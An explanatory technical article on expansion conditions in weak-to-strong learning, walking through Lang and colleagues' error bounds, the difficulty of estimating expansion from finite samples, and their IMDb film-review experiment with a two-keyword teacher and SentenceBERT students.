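# Testing whether expansion conditions hold for real models and datasets in weak-to-strong learning

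## What expansion conditions say and what a test must measure

Weak-to-strong learning is a way to train a machine-learning model when accurate labels are scarce. A strong model, the student, learns from labels produced by a weaker source, the teacher, which may be a smaller language model or a few hand-written rules. The student often ends up more accurate than its teacher, even though some of the teacher's labels are wrong and a flexible enough student would be expected to copy those mistakes. In a large 2023 study, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones and found that this effect was widespread.

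One family of theories explains weak-to-strong generalization by a property of the data called expansion. Roughly, inputs the teacher labels wrongly have many close neighbours that it labels correctly. A student that treats neighbours alike then cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting many of the correctly labelled inputs wrong. When expansion holds, the student's disagreement with the teacher gives a provable upper bound on the student's true error. Whether it holds for a given dataset and model must be tested, but most of the theoretical work has assumed it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves two such bounds and tries to measure the quantities in them on real text.

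### A teacher that knows two words

Their running example is a sorting task. Film reviews are either positive or negative, and the teacher is a rule with two keywords. A review that contains "incredible" gets the label positive, a review that contains "horrible" gets the label negative, and every other review gets no label. (Assume for now that the two words never occur together.)

The covered inputs, S, are the reviews that the rule labels, and the uncovered inputs, T, are those on which it abstains. Most of the theory deals with one true class at a time, so S_i and T_i are the covered and uncovered reviews whose true class is i. A review in S_i is a good point if its weak label is right and a bad point if it is wrong. A bad point from the negative class might contain the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden." The teacher error, α, is the share of bad points in S_i. It can differ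 between classes, and the theory requires 0 < α < 1/2.

When the rule mislabels a review, it gives that review the same wrong label every time. The standard models of noisy labels do not describe this setup, because they assume that a random process corrupts correct labels.

Two measures of the student's error matter from here on. Its weak error is how often it disagrees with the weak labels, which is what training tries to reduce. Its true error is how often it disagrees with the true labels. If its true error on the covered inputs falls below α, pseudolabel correction has occurred. If it does well on the uncovered inputs, which it never saw in training, the name for that is coverage expansion. (The word is unlucky: coverage expansion is an outcome, while expansion on its own is a condition on the data.)

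Whether either happens depends on the student. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a review contains, can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. Its weak error is then zero, but it reproduces the rule's mistakes and has no basis for classifying the uncovered reviews. Lang and colleagues contrast it with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a vector of numbers reflecting its meaning. With the same teacher and labels, that student improves on the rule where the rule applies and does reasonably well where it does not.

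A bound that does not depend on the student is the same in these two cases. Lang and colleagues apply an earlier bound of this kind, by Fu and colleagues, to the same example. The bound is 4α(1 − α) on the covered reviews and 100% on the uncovered ones, where α is the teacher's error. If α is 20%, the bound on the covered reviews is 64%, about three times the teacher's error, and the bound on the uncovered reviews is higher than the error from tossing a coin.

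### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood of an input x, N(x), is the set of inputs that count as close to it. For text, it could be the fluent paraphrases of x, or all inputs within some distance of x in a network's internal representation. The theorems apply to any symmetric choice, meaning that if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. The neighbourhood of a set U, N(U), is the set of all neighbours of its members. For example, rewriting the review about the incredible burden without the keyword gives an uncovered neighbour, and rewriting it again as "a horrible burden" gives a good point. Together, these small edits lead from a wrong weak label to a right one without changing the review's meaning.

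Robustness measures how consistently the student labels an input and such neighbours. At a point x, let r be the probability that the student labels a random neighbour of x differently from x. The student is η-robust at x if r is at most η. The non-robust share ρ is the fraction of a group's inputs at which the student is not η-robust. With η = 0, one neighbour with a different label is enough for failure, a strict condition known as adversarial robustness. With a larger η, the average of r over the group is enough to bound ρ. If that average is γ, ρ is at most γ/η. For example, with γ = 2% and η = 10%, ρ is at most 20%.

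Expansion compares shares of two groups, A and B. Take a set U inside B. It fills some share of B, and its neighbours fill some share of A. A collection of such sets satisfies (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every U in the collection that fills more than a share q of B has

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

P(U | B) is the share of B that U fills, and P(N(U) | A) is the share of A that U's neighbours fill. The number c is in effect the smallest ratio of the second share to the first. If c = 1, the neighbours always fill at least as large a share of A as U fills of B, while c = 0 means that some set has no neighbours in A. The threshold q sensibly exempts small sets, since a single odd review may well have no useful neighbours.

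Lang and colleagues differ from most earlier work in their choice of collection. They require expansion only for the subsets of B that some student in the class under study could generate. A student's mistake set is the inputs in B that it gets wrong, and its non-mistake set is the rest of B. The theorems require expansion for the robust part of each set, meaning the points where the student is η-robust.

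A few stray links can make a neighbourhood look much larger than it is. When η is above 0, robust expansion corrects for this by replacing N(U) with the smallest set of inputs that still carries at least a fraction 1 − η of the link weight attached to U, where a link's weight is the product of the probabilities of its two ends. When η = 0, this is ordinary expansion.

Expansion therefore depends jointly on the data, the neighbourhood and the student class. A proposition in the conference version of *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that if some student in the class can reproduce the weak labels exactly, the expansion that pseudolabel correction requires is absent. For example, the bag-of-words copy of the rule is right on every good review. But if a good review has a bad neighbour, the copy gives the two different labels, so the good review is not a robust point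 and drops out of the set. The remaining reviews have no bad neighbours, so the set's expansion is zero. A richer student class therefore tends to lower c. It may also lower the weak error, which moves the bound in the opposite direction, and the theory does not determine in advance which effect is larger.

### The bound for covered inputs

Theorem B.1 concerns pseudolabel correction in a single class. It needs robust expansion from the good points to the bad points: for every student in the class, the good reviews that it gets right, and at which it is robust, must have enough neighbours among the bad reviews. Call the student's weak error on the covered inputs of the class w. The theorem applies to a student if the share of covered inputs at which it either disagrees with the weak label or is non-robust is at most 1 − q − α. Then

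true error on S_i ≤ (w − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

The quantity c′ is the same expansion, restated relative to all the covered inputs of the class and not just the good ones.

The proof starts from the good reviews that the student gets right. By expansion, their neighbours include a certain share of the bad reviews. Because the student is robust, it gives those bad reviews the same label as their neighbours, which is the correct one. Each correction is a disagreement with the teacher, so it counts toward the weak error. The rest of the weak error comes from good reviews that the student gets wrong. Since w is known and expansion forces many corrections, little of the weak error can come from real mistakes.

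With c = 0 and ρ = 0, the formula reduces to w + α, the trivial bound, which adds the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher to the teacher's error rate. With c = 1 and ρ = 0, it becomes (w − α)/(1 − 2α), the error rate of a student whose mistakes are statistically independent of the teacher's. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and solving for the student's error rate under independence gives this expression. Expansion between 0 and 1 falls, in a sense, between knowing nothing about how the two sets of mistakes are related and knowing that they are independent.

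Suppose that of 100 covered reviews of one class, 80 are good and 20 are bad, so α is 20%. The student does as follows.

| | Good reviews | Bad reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 76 | 16 |
| Student wrong | 4 | 4 |

The student disagrees with the teacher on the 4 good reviews it gets wrong and the 16 bad reviews it corrects, so the weak error is 20%. Suppose that the student is robust everywhere, that the neighbours of the 76 good reviews it gets right reach exactly the 16 corrected reviews, and that no other student in the class expands less. Then c = (16/20)/(76/80) = 0.84, and c′ = 0.87. The numerator of the bound is 0.20 − 0.148 = 0.052 and the denominator is 0.652, which gives a bound of 8%, compared with a teacher error of 20%. The precondition holds for any q up to 60%.

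The student's actual error is also 8 per cent, or 8 reviews in 100. The match is exact only because the toy case has no slack. If looser paraphrases brought the other four bad reviews within reach of the 76 as well, expansion would appear to rise. But the student gets those four wrong, so every good review next to one of them would now have a neighbour with a different label and, at η = 0, would no longer be robust. For this student, a wider neighbourhood cannot increase expansion without reducing robustness. In real measurements too, a value of c means little until someone has measured ρ on the same neighbourhood.

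A bound is informative here if it falls below the teacher's error. Rearranging the formula shows that this requires w < 2c′α(1 − α − ρ). In the toy case, with ρ = 0, c must exceed about 0.57. At c = 0.5 the theorem would still hold, but the bound would be 22.9%, which is too high to be informative. At c = 0.84, each percentage point of non-robust share adds about half a point to the bound, which stays informative until ρ reaches 22.5%.

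Lang and colleagues also state a simpler bound in their main text, Theorem 4.1, whose terms are easier to interpret. It is looser than Theorem B.1, giving 14.7% rather than 8% in the toy case. Their experiments use Theorem B.1.

### The bound for uncovered inputs

Theorem B.2 concerns the reviews without a keyword, and it needs expansion in two directions at once. The student's mistake sets in T_i must expand to the good covered reviews, at a rate c₁. Its non-mistake sets in T_i must expand to the bad covered reviews, at a rate c₂. Write ρ_T for the non-robust share among the uncovered inputs. The precondition is w + ρ_T < c₁(1 − q − α), and the bound is

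true error on T_i ≤ (1 + α / (c_min/c_max − 2α)) · ρ_T + max(q, (w − c₂α) / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α)),

where c_min and c_max are the smaller and the larger of c₁ and c₂. (The printed theorem has the robust share in the place of ρ_T, a slip that the proof puts right.) The proof divides by both denominators, so both must be positive. The theorem does not list this among its conditions, and a test has to check it separately, because a small c₁ next to a large c₂ can violate it.

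The proof again counts disagreements with the teacher. If the student gets an uncovered review wrong, it gives the same wrong label to that review's good covered neighbours, where the teacher is correct, so the two disagree there. If the student gets an uncovered review right, it also gives the right label to that review's bad covered neighbours, where the teacher is wrong, so they disagree there too. These two kinds of disagreement cannot overlap, because one occurs only on good points and the other only on bad points. Their total therefore cannot exceed w, which limits the share of uncovered reviews that the student gets wrong. The precondition rules out the one case where this argument would fail, a student that is wrong on almost every uncovered review.

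Suppose the toy case also has 1,000 uncovered reviews of the same class, and the student gets 100 of them wrong. The neighbours of those 100 include the 4 good covered reviews that the student gets wrong, so c₁ = (4/80)/(100/1,000) = 0.5. The neighbours of the other 900 include the 16 corrected reviews, so c₂ = (16/20)/(900/1,000) = 0.89. With full robustness and q no larger than 10%, the bound is 10%. The meaningful baseline here is random guessing, which has an error of 50% with two classes, rather than teacher error, because the teacher gives no answer on these inputs.

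Lang and colleagues also prove Theorem B.3, a bound that needs only the first kind of expansion. Without robustness failures, the bound is the larger of q and w/(c₁(1 − α)). On the toy numbers it gives 50%, the same as random guessing. B.3 counts all 20 points of the weak error towards the student's mistakes, while B.2 can count 16 of them as corrections. Most of B.2's strength comes from the second expansion condition, the counterintuitive requirement that uncovered reviews have neighbours with wrong labels.

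Small errors in the inputs to Theorem B.2 can produce large errors in its output. In the toy case, raising w by one percentage point raises the covered bound by about 1.5 points and the uncovered bound by 4.5. Each percentage point of non-robust share among the uncovered reviews adds another 2.2 points, so a student that is non-robust on just 5% of them has a bound of 21%, not 10%.

### What a test must supply

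Putting numbers into the two bounds takes five quantities, each of them for every class.

| Quantity | Meaning | Role of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error, α | Share of bad points among the covered inputs | Necessary |
| Weak error, w | Student's disagreement with the weak labels on covered inputs | Only to sort inputs by class |
| Expansion, c (or c₁ and c₂) | Smallest ratio of neighbour share to set share, over all students in the class | Necessary |
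| Threshold, q | Size below which a set need not expand | A choice by the tester; comparing a set with it takes true labels |
| Non-robust share, ρ (or ρ_T) | Share of inputs at which more than a fraction η of neighbours get another label | Only to sort inputs by class |

Expansion is by far the hardest of these to measure. It requires true labels both to identify a student's mistakes and to check that a supposed neighbour has the same label. A paraphrase that turns a negative review into a lukewarm positive one, for example, invalidates the argument. Expansion also requires a minimum over a whole class of students, and a tester can train only a few of them.

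The threshold q is easy to overlook because nobody estimates it, but a higher q makes the expansion condition easier to satisfy and the guarantee weaker. In Theorem B.1, q appears only in the precondition, where a larger value leaves less room for weak error and non-robust points. In Theorem B.2, q also limits how low the bound can go. If the tester exempts all sets below 15% of the uncovered inputs, the bound cannot fall below 15%, however strong the expansion is.

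Robustness needs the fewest labels to test, since the test requires only a trained student and a fair sample of each neighbourhood. A larger η lowers the non-robust share for a given student, but it also allows more links to be removed, which can lower the robust expansion. It would therefore be a mistake to combine c at η = 0 with ρ at a larger, more favourable η in one formula.

The test requires true labels, and anyone who has those and a trained student can count the student's mistakes directly, without a bound. Lang and colleagues accept that their check has no algorithmic purpose and offer it as evidence that the assumptions hold in the real world and that the bounds track actual gains. Such a test assesses whether expansion explains why students outperform their teachers. If measured expansion is high where students do so and low where they do not, the explanation gains support. If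 students improve just as much where measured expansion is near zero, something else is probably responsible, or the tester chose the wrong neighbourhood.

The later paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) reuses the split into covered and uncovered inputs, the good and bad points, and the definitions of expansion. It adds an account of which data points give rise to expansion.

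### Why earlier theories assumed expansion

Expansion entered this field as a weaker substitute for an assumption that was too strong. In co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, every example has two "views", such as the words on a web page and the links that lead to it. Their analysis assumes that the two views are independent given the true class. Lang and colleagues show that if the teacher uses one view and the student the other, c = 1 and q = 0 follow from independence, so expansion does not need to be measured. They also show that the student is perfectly robust if neighbours are examples that share the student's view. Real views are rarely independent, so Balcan, Blum and Yang later replaced independence with an expansion condition, which is more plausible but may not hold for a given dataset.

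Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, applied the idea to neural networks that learn from another model's labels. Their c is on a different scale. It compares a set's neighbourhood with the set itself inside one class, so c = 4 means every sufficiently small set has a neighbourhood at least four times its size (or one that fills the class). They require c above 3 and a teacher that is wrong on less than a third of each class. A student that minimises a suitable mixture of weak error and inconsistency between neighbours then has a true error of at most 2/(c − 1) times the teacher's, plus a term for neighbouring inputs that belong to different classes. Requiring c above 3 keeps the factor 2/(c − 1) below 1.

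Wei and colleagues give a good reason for not measuring c on their training data. Expansion is a property of the whole population of possible inputs, and a sample from that population generally does not have it. One of their examples is a mixture of Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, where two points are neighbours if they are within 1/√d of each other. In 10,000 dimensions that distance is 0.01, while two random points from the same cloud are on the order of 1 apart. The population expands by a factor of 1.5 for sets up to half a class, but in any sample of realistic size no two points are neighbours, so a naive measurement would return zero. Verifying the assumption would require access to the population, so Wei and colleagues used an image generator as a stand-in and otherwise argued from distributions for which they could prove expansion.

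Computation is a second obstacle. The classical condition covers every subset below a certain size, and even 100 points have about 10³⁰ subsets. Deciding exactly whether the condition holds is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP.

The older conditions also fit weak teachers badly. Applying Wei et al.'s theorem to a teacher that abstains means counting each abstention as a mistake. The teacher must then label at least two-thirds of all inputs, far more than a rule with two keywords labels. Wei et al.'s consistency measure also counts an input as a failure if any permitted change to it alters the label, but in practice students improve on their teachers without the special training that such robustness would require.

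Lang and colleagues removed part of the difficulty by limiting the condition to sets that actual students generate. The collection of sets is then no more complex than the student class, which they prove for two labels. For a linear classifier on a fixed representation, that complexity is modest enough for a finite sample to control. The sample still contains almost no neighbours, so a tester has to produce them.

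## Estimating expansion from a finite sample

The film-review dataset has 25,000 test reviews. The keyword rule covers about 1,000 of the negative ones and gets about 110 wrong and 890 right. To measure the expansion in Theorem B.1, a tester could look for neighbours among all 97,900 pairs of one wrongly labelled and one correctly labelled review. If neighbours are paraphrases of each other, this search will almost certainly find none, because two reviewers practically never write the same review in different words. As Wei and colleagues point out for Gaussian clouds, a population can expand even when a sample from it contains no neighbours, and the same is true of text.

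Some theories do rely on links within the sample. Pukdee and colleagues, for example, study label propagation, which passes labels between inputs along such links, and assume that the sample's own graph expands. Lang and colleagues make their assumption about the population, so they need another source of neighbours.

### Generating the missing neighbours

Their solution is a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure n that takes an input x from group A and produces a neighbour n(x) in group B. In the film-review experiment, language models serve as the oracle by rewriting reviews. For pseudolabel correction, A is the bad points of a class and B is its good points, so the models take a review that the rule mislabels and rewrite it as a review of the same class that the rule labels correctly. For coverage expansion, they rewrite covered reviews as uncovered ones.

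Let U be a set in B that some student generates. If n(x) is in U, then x has a neighbour in U, so x belongs to N(U). Therefore

P(N(U) | A) ≥ P(n(x) ∈ U | x ∈ A).

The right-hand side takes only a sample from A and the oracle to estimate. With n_A inputs from A and n_B inputs from B, the estimate of U's expansion is

ĉ(U) = [(number of x in the A sample with n(x) ∈ U) / n_A] ÷ [(number of x in the B sample with x ∈ U) / n_B].

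For pseudolabel correction, if we leave robustness aside, this is the student's accuracy on the rewritten bad reviews divided by its accuracy on the good reviews.

The oracle can only understate a set's expansion, since it tries only one neighbour of x and x may have others in U. In the toy case from the previous section, the student got 76 of 80 good reviews and 16 of 20 bad ones right, so the ratio was 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. If the student gets the oracle's paraphrase of one of those 16 bad reviews wrong, the estimate falls to 0.75/0.95 = 0.79, even if the student would have got another paraphrase right.

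At η = 0, such a loss can occur only where the student is not robust. Suppose x has a neighbour in U, where the student is right and robust. Then the student is also right about x. If n(x) is outside U, the student is either wrong about n(x) or not robust there. If it is wrong about n(x), it gives the neighbours x and n(x) different labels, so it is not robust at n(x) in that case either. The oracle's answer is therefore exact for a perfectly robust student.

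Lang and colleagues assume nothing about how the oracle's outputs are distributed. A rewritten review may be unlike a typical one, as long as it has a positive probability of occurring in B. The estimator therefore applies only to ordinary expansion. Robust expansion with η above 0 allows the removal of a small fraction of the link weight, and a link to a text that almost nobody would write has very little weight. One generated neighbour shows that a link exists but not how much weight it has, so ĉ(U) is not a lower bound on robust expansion. A tester who uses it has to measure the non-robust share at η = 0 as well.

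### A guarantee for every student at once

Lang and colleagues state in their abstract that expansion can be checked from finite data. The basis for this is Theorem D.1, which limits how far ĉ(U) can exceed its population value for all sets U in a collection simultaneously. It assumes that the oracle is fixed before sampling and that every set in the collection fills at least a share q̄ of B. Write c(U) for the value that ĉ(U) would approach with unlimited data, d for the VC dimension of the collection, m for n_A + n_B, and γ for n_B·q̄/n_A. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every U in the collection satisfies

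ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(4 + √γ) · √[(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / (n_A·q̄²)].

The inequality gives a useful lower bound on a set's true expansion. The true expansion is at least c(U), because the oracle can only underestimate it, and c(U) is at least ĉ(U) minus the margin on the right-hand side.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a collection of sets or classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the collection can split in every possible way. A linear classifier with an intercept on k numbers has a VC dimension of k + 1. The student in the film-review experiment is a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which have 768 numbers, so its VC dimension is 769.

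Theorem D.1 uses the VC dimension of the sets, not of the students, and Proposition D.1 connects the two when there are only two classes. With two classes, a student that gets an input wrong must have given it the opposite label, so its mistakes determine its labels. If the mistake sets can pick out every subset of some k inputs, the students can give those k inputs every possible labelling. The mistake sets therefore have a VC dimension of at most 769, like the students.

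The following calculation applies Lang and colleagues' formula to their dataset, which they do not do themselves. For the negative class, n_A = 110, n_B = 890 and d = 769. At 95% confidence and with q̄ = 1, the most favourable value, γ = 8.1, the first factor is 27.4 and the square root is 3.7, so the margin is about 101. The ratio being estimated can hardly exceed 1, because a good student's non-mistake set fills most of B, so the theorem cannot certify any expansion at this sample size.

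The formula also seems to contain a slip. The last line of the proof has a factor γ in the exponent, and solving that line for the margin puts γ in the denominator under the square root. The stated formula omits it. With γ restored, the margin for the negative class drops to 36, which is just as useless. (When γ is below 1, the correction makes the margin larger.)

With the same proportions and the corrected formula, a margin of 0.1 requires about 110 million bad reviews of one class. The rule mislabels about 0.44% of all reviews in this way, so the tester would have to collect around 25 billion reviews. More good reviews alone would not help much, because the number of bad ones limits the precision. An accurate teacher makes the shortage worse, since it leaves fewer bad points to sample.

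The constants are loose, but better ones would not fix this. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can produce any labelling of 769 points, unless the points lie in a special position. So some linear classifier gets all 110 rewritten reviews wrong and 659 of the 890 good reviews right. Its non-mistake set covers at least 74% of the good sample, and its ĉ is zero. An exact search over all linear classifiers would find this set, or another with the same score, whatever the population. The classifier fits accidents of the sample, and 110 bad reviews are too few to detect this.

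Theorem D.1 shows that, in principle, one could determine from enough data whether expansion holds for a student class of limited complexity. Earlier expansion theories had not shown this.

### Robust points complicate the count

Proposition D.1 covers only mistake sets, but the error bounds require expansion for the robust part of those sets. Whether a point is robust depends on the student's labels across its whole neighbourhood, so a simple student class can generate very complicated robust sets.

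*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example from strategic classification, where people can change their features within limits to obtain a favourable decision. A person gets a positive decision if the classifier accepts at least one point within reach, so the people who fail are those whose whole neighbourhood the classifier rejects. If all of them deserved a positive label, they are exactly the classifier's robust mistakes at η = 0. The result therefore carries over directly.

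The construction uses points on a line, with one classifier for each subset of the numbers 1 to n. Each classifier accepts one point just above each number in its subset and rejects everything else. The decimals of the accepted points encode the subset, so no two classifiers accept the same point, and the VC dimension of the class is 1. Now let each point reach anything within a distance of 1/3. Whatever the decimals are, the point 4⅓ can reach an accepted point exactly when 4 is in the subset. The n points 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on can therefore receive every possible labelling, and n can be arbitrarily large. Filmus and colleagues extend this to a single class of VC dimension 1 for which the induced class has infinite VC dimension.

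The coding idea appeared earlier in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), which proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large for the sets of inputs on which some permitted change makes a classifier wrong. The complement of such a set contains the robust non-mistakes, which are the inputs where the classifier is right throughout the neighbourhood. Theorem B.1 requires sets of this kind to expand.

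These are worst cases, and they can be avoided in several ways. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) attributes them to particular combinations of classifiers and perturbations for which the "margin class" has infinite VC dimension. The margin class contains, for each classifier, the set of inputs whose label a permitted perturbation would change. If both the student class and its margin class have finite VC dimension, so do the intersections of mistake sets with robust points, and Theorem D.1 applies with a larger d.

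For linear students, d stays at 769 if the neighbourhoods are balls in the embedding space. The points at which the student gives the negative label to the whole ball lie on one side of a shifted boundary, so they form another half-space. Paraphrases do not form balls, but d can still be bounded if each review has at most k of them. The student's labels on m reviews and all their paraphrases determine which of the m are robust, so the number of possible robust sets is at most the number of ways to label m(k + 1) points. This raises d by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. With a million paraphrases per review, d is at most about 20,000. The bound still holds, but the margin of error, which was already too wide to be useful, becomes several times wider.

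### Searching for the worst student

Even with unlimited data, estimating expansion requires finding the set with the smallest ratio. Checking expansion over all subsets is coNP-complete. Lang and colleagues use a heuristic and leave open whether an efficient search exists for the smaller collection of sets that a student class generates.

Lang and colleagues narrow the class to students that the training procedure can produce. If training is deterministic once the data are fixed, each training set leads to one student, and each student generates one set U. Their heuristic is to train students on random subsets of the training data, compute ĉ(U) for each student on separate test samples, and keep the smallest value. In the film-review experiment, they trained five students, each on a random 80% of the covered training reviews.

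Five students are a small sample, and they are likely to be similar because any two of their training sets share about 80% of their reviews. If a sixth student were trained in the same way, all six would be equally likely to have the lowest ĉ, so the sixth would have a one-in-six chance of falling below the previous minimum. With 95% confidence, the minimum of five shows only that no more than 45% of such students would score lower. Reducing this bound to 1% would take about 300 students, which seems feasible for a linear classifier that trains for 500 steps on stored embeddings. Even then, the result would describe nearly all students from this training procedure, while the theorem concerns the worst one.

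The published value of c therefore contains errors in opposite directions. The oracle understates the expansion of each set, which loosens the error bound but keeps it valid. The search overstates the minimum because it misses worse students, and this can make the error bound too low. Sampling noise adds a further error, and picking the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to lower the result. Readers cannot tell from the published value which error is largest, so it is an estimate of c rather than a lower bound.

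The worst student in the class can be far worse than those a search finds. The extreme case is a student that copies the teacher exactly, like the bag-of-words classifier. By Proposition 4.1 in the conference version of Lang and colleagues' paper, a single such student in the class makes the class-wide condition fail.

This also matters when the student is an imperfect copy. At η = 0, a student that is right and robust at a good point is also right about every bad neighbour of that point. So the student has corrected the teacher on every bad point that its robust non-mistake set reaches. If a student corrects 5% of the bad points and is right and robust on 95% of the good ones, the ratio for its set is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

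This makes the class-wide condition look rather demanding. For c to be 0.8 across all linear classifiers on these embeddings, every one of them that is right and robust on nearly all good reviews would have to correct at least about three-quarters of the teacher's mistakes. A few pathological linear classifiers are enough to violate that. Lang and colleagues' students do not include such classifiers because training penalises large weights and stops early when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels stops improving. Measured expansion therefore depends partly on the training procedure. This does not undermine the explanation, since a student's gains also depend on its training, but it does mean that "linear classifiers on SentenceBERT" is too broad a description of the class for which anyone has measured c.

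### One student needs only its own set

A tester who wants a bound for one existing student does not need to search for the worst student. This follows from the proof of Theorem B.1, although Lang and colleagues do not present it as a separate result.

Take a trained student f, and let V be the good points at which f is right and robust. The proof first uses the precondition to show that V fills more than a share q of the good points. The expansion assumption then applies to V, which gives

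P(f is right | bad points) ≥ c · P(V | good points).

The proof uses expansion nowhere else, and the rest is arithmetic about where f disagrees with the teacher. The argument does not depend on the other students in the class, so V's own ratio can replace the class-wide minimum. The threshold q and the precondition also become unnecessary, because they serve only to ensure that V is large enough to expand, and the tester can measure V directly.

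The class-wide version gives a guarantee in advance, for whichever student training produces. Once a student exists, ordinary statistics are enough if the tester draws fresh data. Reviews that influenced the student's weights, or the decision when to stop training, would make the estimate too optimistic.

Suppose a fixed, fully robust student gets 846 of the 890 good reviews right and 88 of the 110 rewritten bad reviews right. Then ĉ = 0.800/0.951 = 0.84. A standard confidence interval for the ratio of two independent proportions gives a lower limit of 0.78, with 95% confidence. If the tester has five students and wants all five limits to hold together, using 99% confidence for each is enough. For a student with these results, that lowers the limit only to 0.75.

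The table compares the methods on these numbers. Lemma D.1, in the third row, applies to one fixed set and is an intermediate step in the proof of Theorem D.1. The last column shows the result of substituting each method's lower limit on c into Theorem B.1, with the teacher error of 11% and the weak error of 13.2% treated as exactly known.

| Method | Subtract from ĉ | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|
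| All linear students, Theorem D.1 as printed | 101 | 24% (trivial) |
| All linear students, γ restored | 36 | 24% (trivial) |
| One fixed student, Lemma D.1 | 0.33 | 14% |
| Five fixed students, ordinary intervals | 0.09 | 9% |
| One fixed student, ordinary interval | 0.06 | 8% |

Only the last two rows give an informative bound, meaning one below the teacher's error of 11%. Most of the improvement comes from no longer requiring the bound to hold for all linear students. Covering five students instead of one loosens the bound only slightly.

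However, with ĉ = 0.84 and no allowance for sampling error, Theorem B.1 gives a bound of 6.6%, which is the same as the student's actual error (44 good and 22 bad reviews wrong out of 1,000). To see why they match, let a be the student's accuracy on all covered reviews of the class and b its accuracy on the bad ones. For a fully robust student, c′ equals b/a, and with two classes the formula in Theorem B.1 then simplifies to 1 − a, which is the student's error rate on those covered reviews.

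A close match between the bound and the true error is poor evidence for the theory if c comes from the same student. The tester has measured accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews and on rewritten versions of the mislabelled ones, and the formula has combined the two. The test can establish whether the student treats a mislabelled review and its rewritten version alike, which is a falsifiable claim about robustness.

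Theorem B.2, on the uncovered inputs, has the same structure. Its proof uses only the expansion of the student's own mistake set and non-mistake set. But the share of uncovered inputs that the student gets wrong is in the denominator of the mistake set's ratio, and apart from robustness failures, that share is what the theorem is supposed to bound. The ratio is also harder to estimate precisely, because mistakes are rare. If the student gets 44 of 890 rewritten good reviews wrong, sampling error alone makes c₁ uncertain by nearly 30% in either direction, compared with about 10% for the ratio in the covered case.

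## The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues ran their check on IMDb, a public dataset of 50,000 film reviews. Half of the reviews are for training and half for testing, and each half has equal numbers of negative (class 0) and positive (class 1) reviews.

### The rule and the student

The teacher is a version of the two-word rule that counts the occurrences of "incredible" and "horrible", gives the label that goes with the more frequent word, and abstains on a tie. It covers 6% of the reviews, or about 1,500 in each half, and roughly two-thirds of these are negative. The rule correctly labels 89.5% of the covered negative reviews but only 67.1% of the covered positive ones. About a third of the covered positive reviews use "horrible" more often than "incredible", perhaps because people who admire a war film still describe horrible events.

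Each of the five students was a linear classifier on fixed SentenceBERT embeddings, trained on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, or about 1,200 reviews. Lang and colleagues used the weak labels of the other 20% to decide when to stop training. Many papers on weak supervision use true labels for this, which raises accuracy considerably but leaks information about them into training. Lang and colleagues also kept their first choice of learning rate and weight decay, so true labels had almost no way to influence the students.

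The students' average accuracy on all 25,000 test reviews is 81.8%. The rule has about the same accuracy, 82%, on the few reviews it covers. The same kind of classifier reaches 89.4% when trained on true labels.

### Building the neighbours

Two reviews are neighbours here if a pretrained paraphrase model could turn one into the other. The oracle takes up to three steps to produce neighbours in a particular group.

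1. The paraphrase model rewrites a covered review. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a score. Lang and colleagues set the scores of "horrible" and "incredible" to minus infinity, so the model can never choose them, and the new version is uncovered.
2. If the target is a good point, GPT-4, a large language model, paraphrases a randomly chosen sentence of the new version and puts in the keyword that fits the true class. Lang and colleagues repeat this until the rule labels the result correctly.
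3. A classifier trained on true labels checks each new version, and Lang and colleagues discard those that it assigns to the wrong class.

In the review about the "incredible burden", the first step turns those words into "a burden", and the second into "a horrible burden".

The second and third steps could both inflate c. The classifier that checks paraphrases in the third step is wrong on 10.6% of test reviews, and it uses the same embeddings as the student. The paraphrases that pass are therefore likely to be ones whose class is easy to read from those embeddings, which could make the student look too accurate on rewritten reviews. The second step inserts the word that the student has learned to associate with the review's true class, so a student that merely reacts to "horrible" would appear to have carried a correct label from one review to its neighbour.

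### Results on the covered reviews

For each class, Lang and colleagues report the smallest expansion and the largest errors among the five students.

| | Negative reviews (class 0) | Positive reviews (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher error, α | 11% | 33% |
| Weak error, w | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on true error | 5% | 37% |
| True error | 4% | 35% |

They compute the bounds from Theorem B.1 with the robustness term left out, which amounts to setting ρ = 0. For the negative reviews, with c = 0.848 before rounding, the calculation is:

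- c′ = 0.848 / (1 − 0.11 + 0.848 × 0.11) = 0.848 / 0.983 = 0.862
- α(2c′ − 1) = 0.11 × 0.725 = 0.080
- numerator: 0.12 − 0.080 = 0.040
- denominator: 1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11 = 0.810
- bound: 0.040 / 0.810 = 0.050, or 5%

This bound is less than half of the teacher's error, so it is informative. The same steps give a bound of 37% for the positive reviews, which is above the teacher's error of 33%. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish a case where pseudolabel correction occurs from one where it does not.

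The second half of that conclusion is uncertain. With these values of α and w, the bound for the positive reviews would be informative if c were above 0.56, and the measured value is 0.50. But the test half has only about 165 positive reviews that the rule gets wrong. For a single student with these results, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 0.41 to 0.61, so the true value could be on either side of 0.56.

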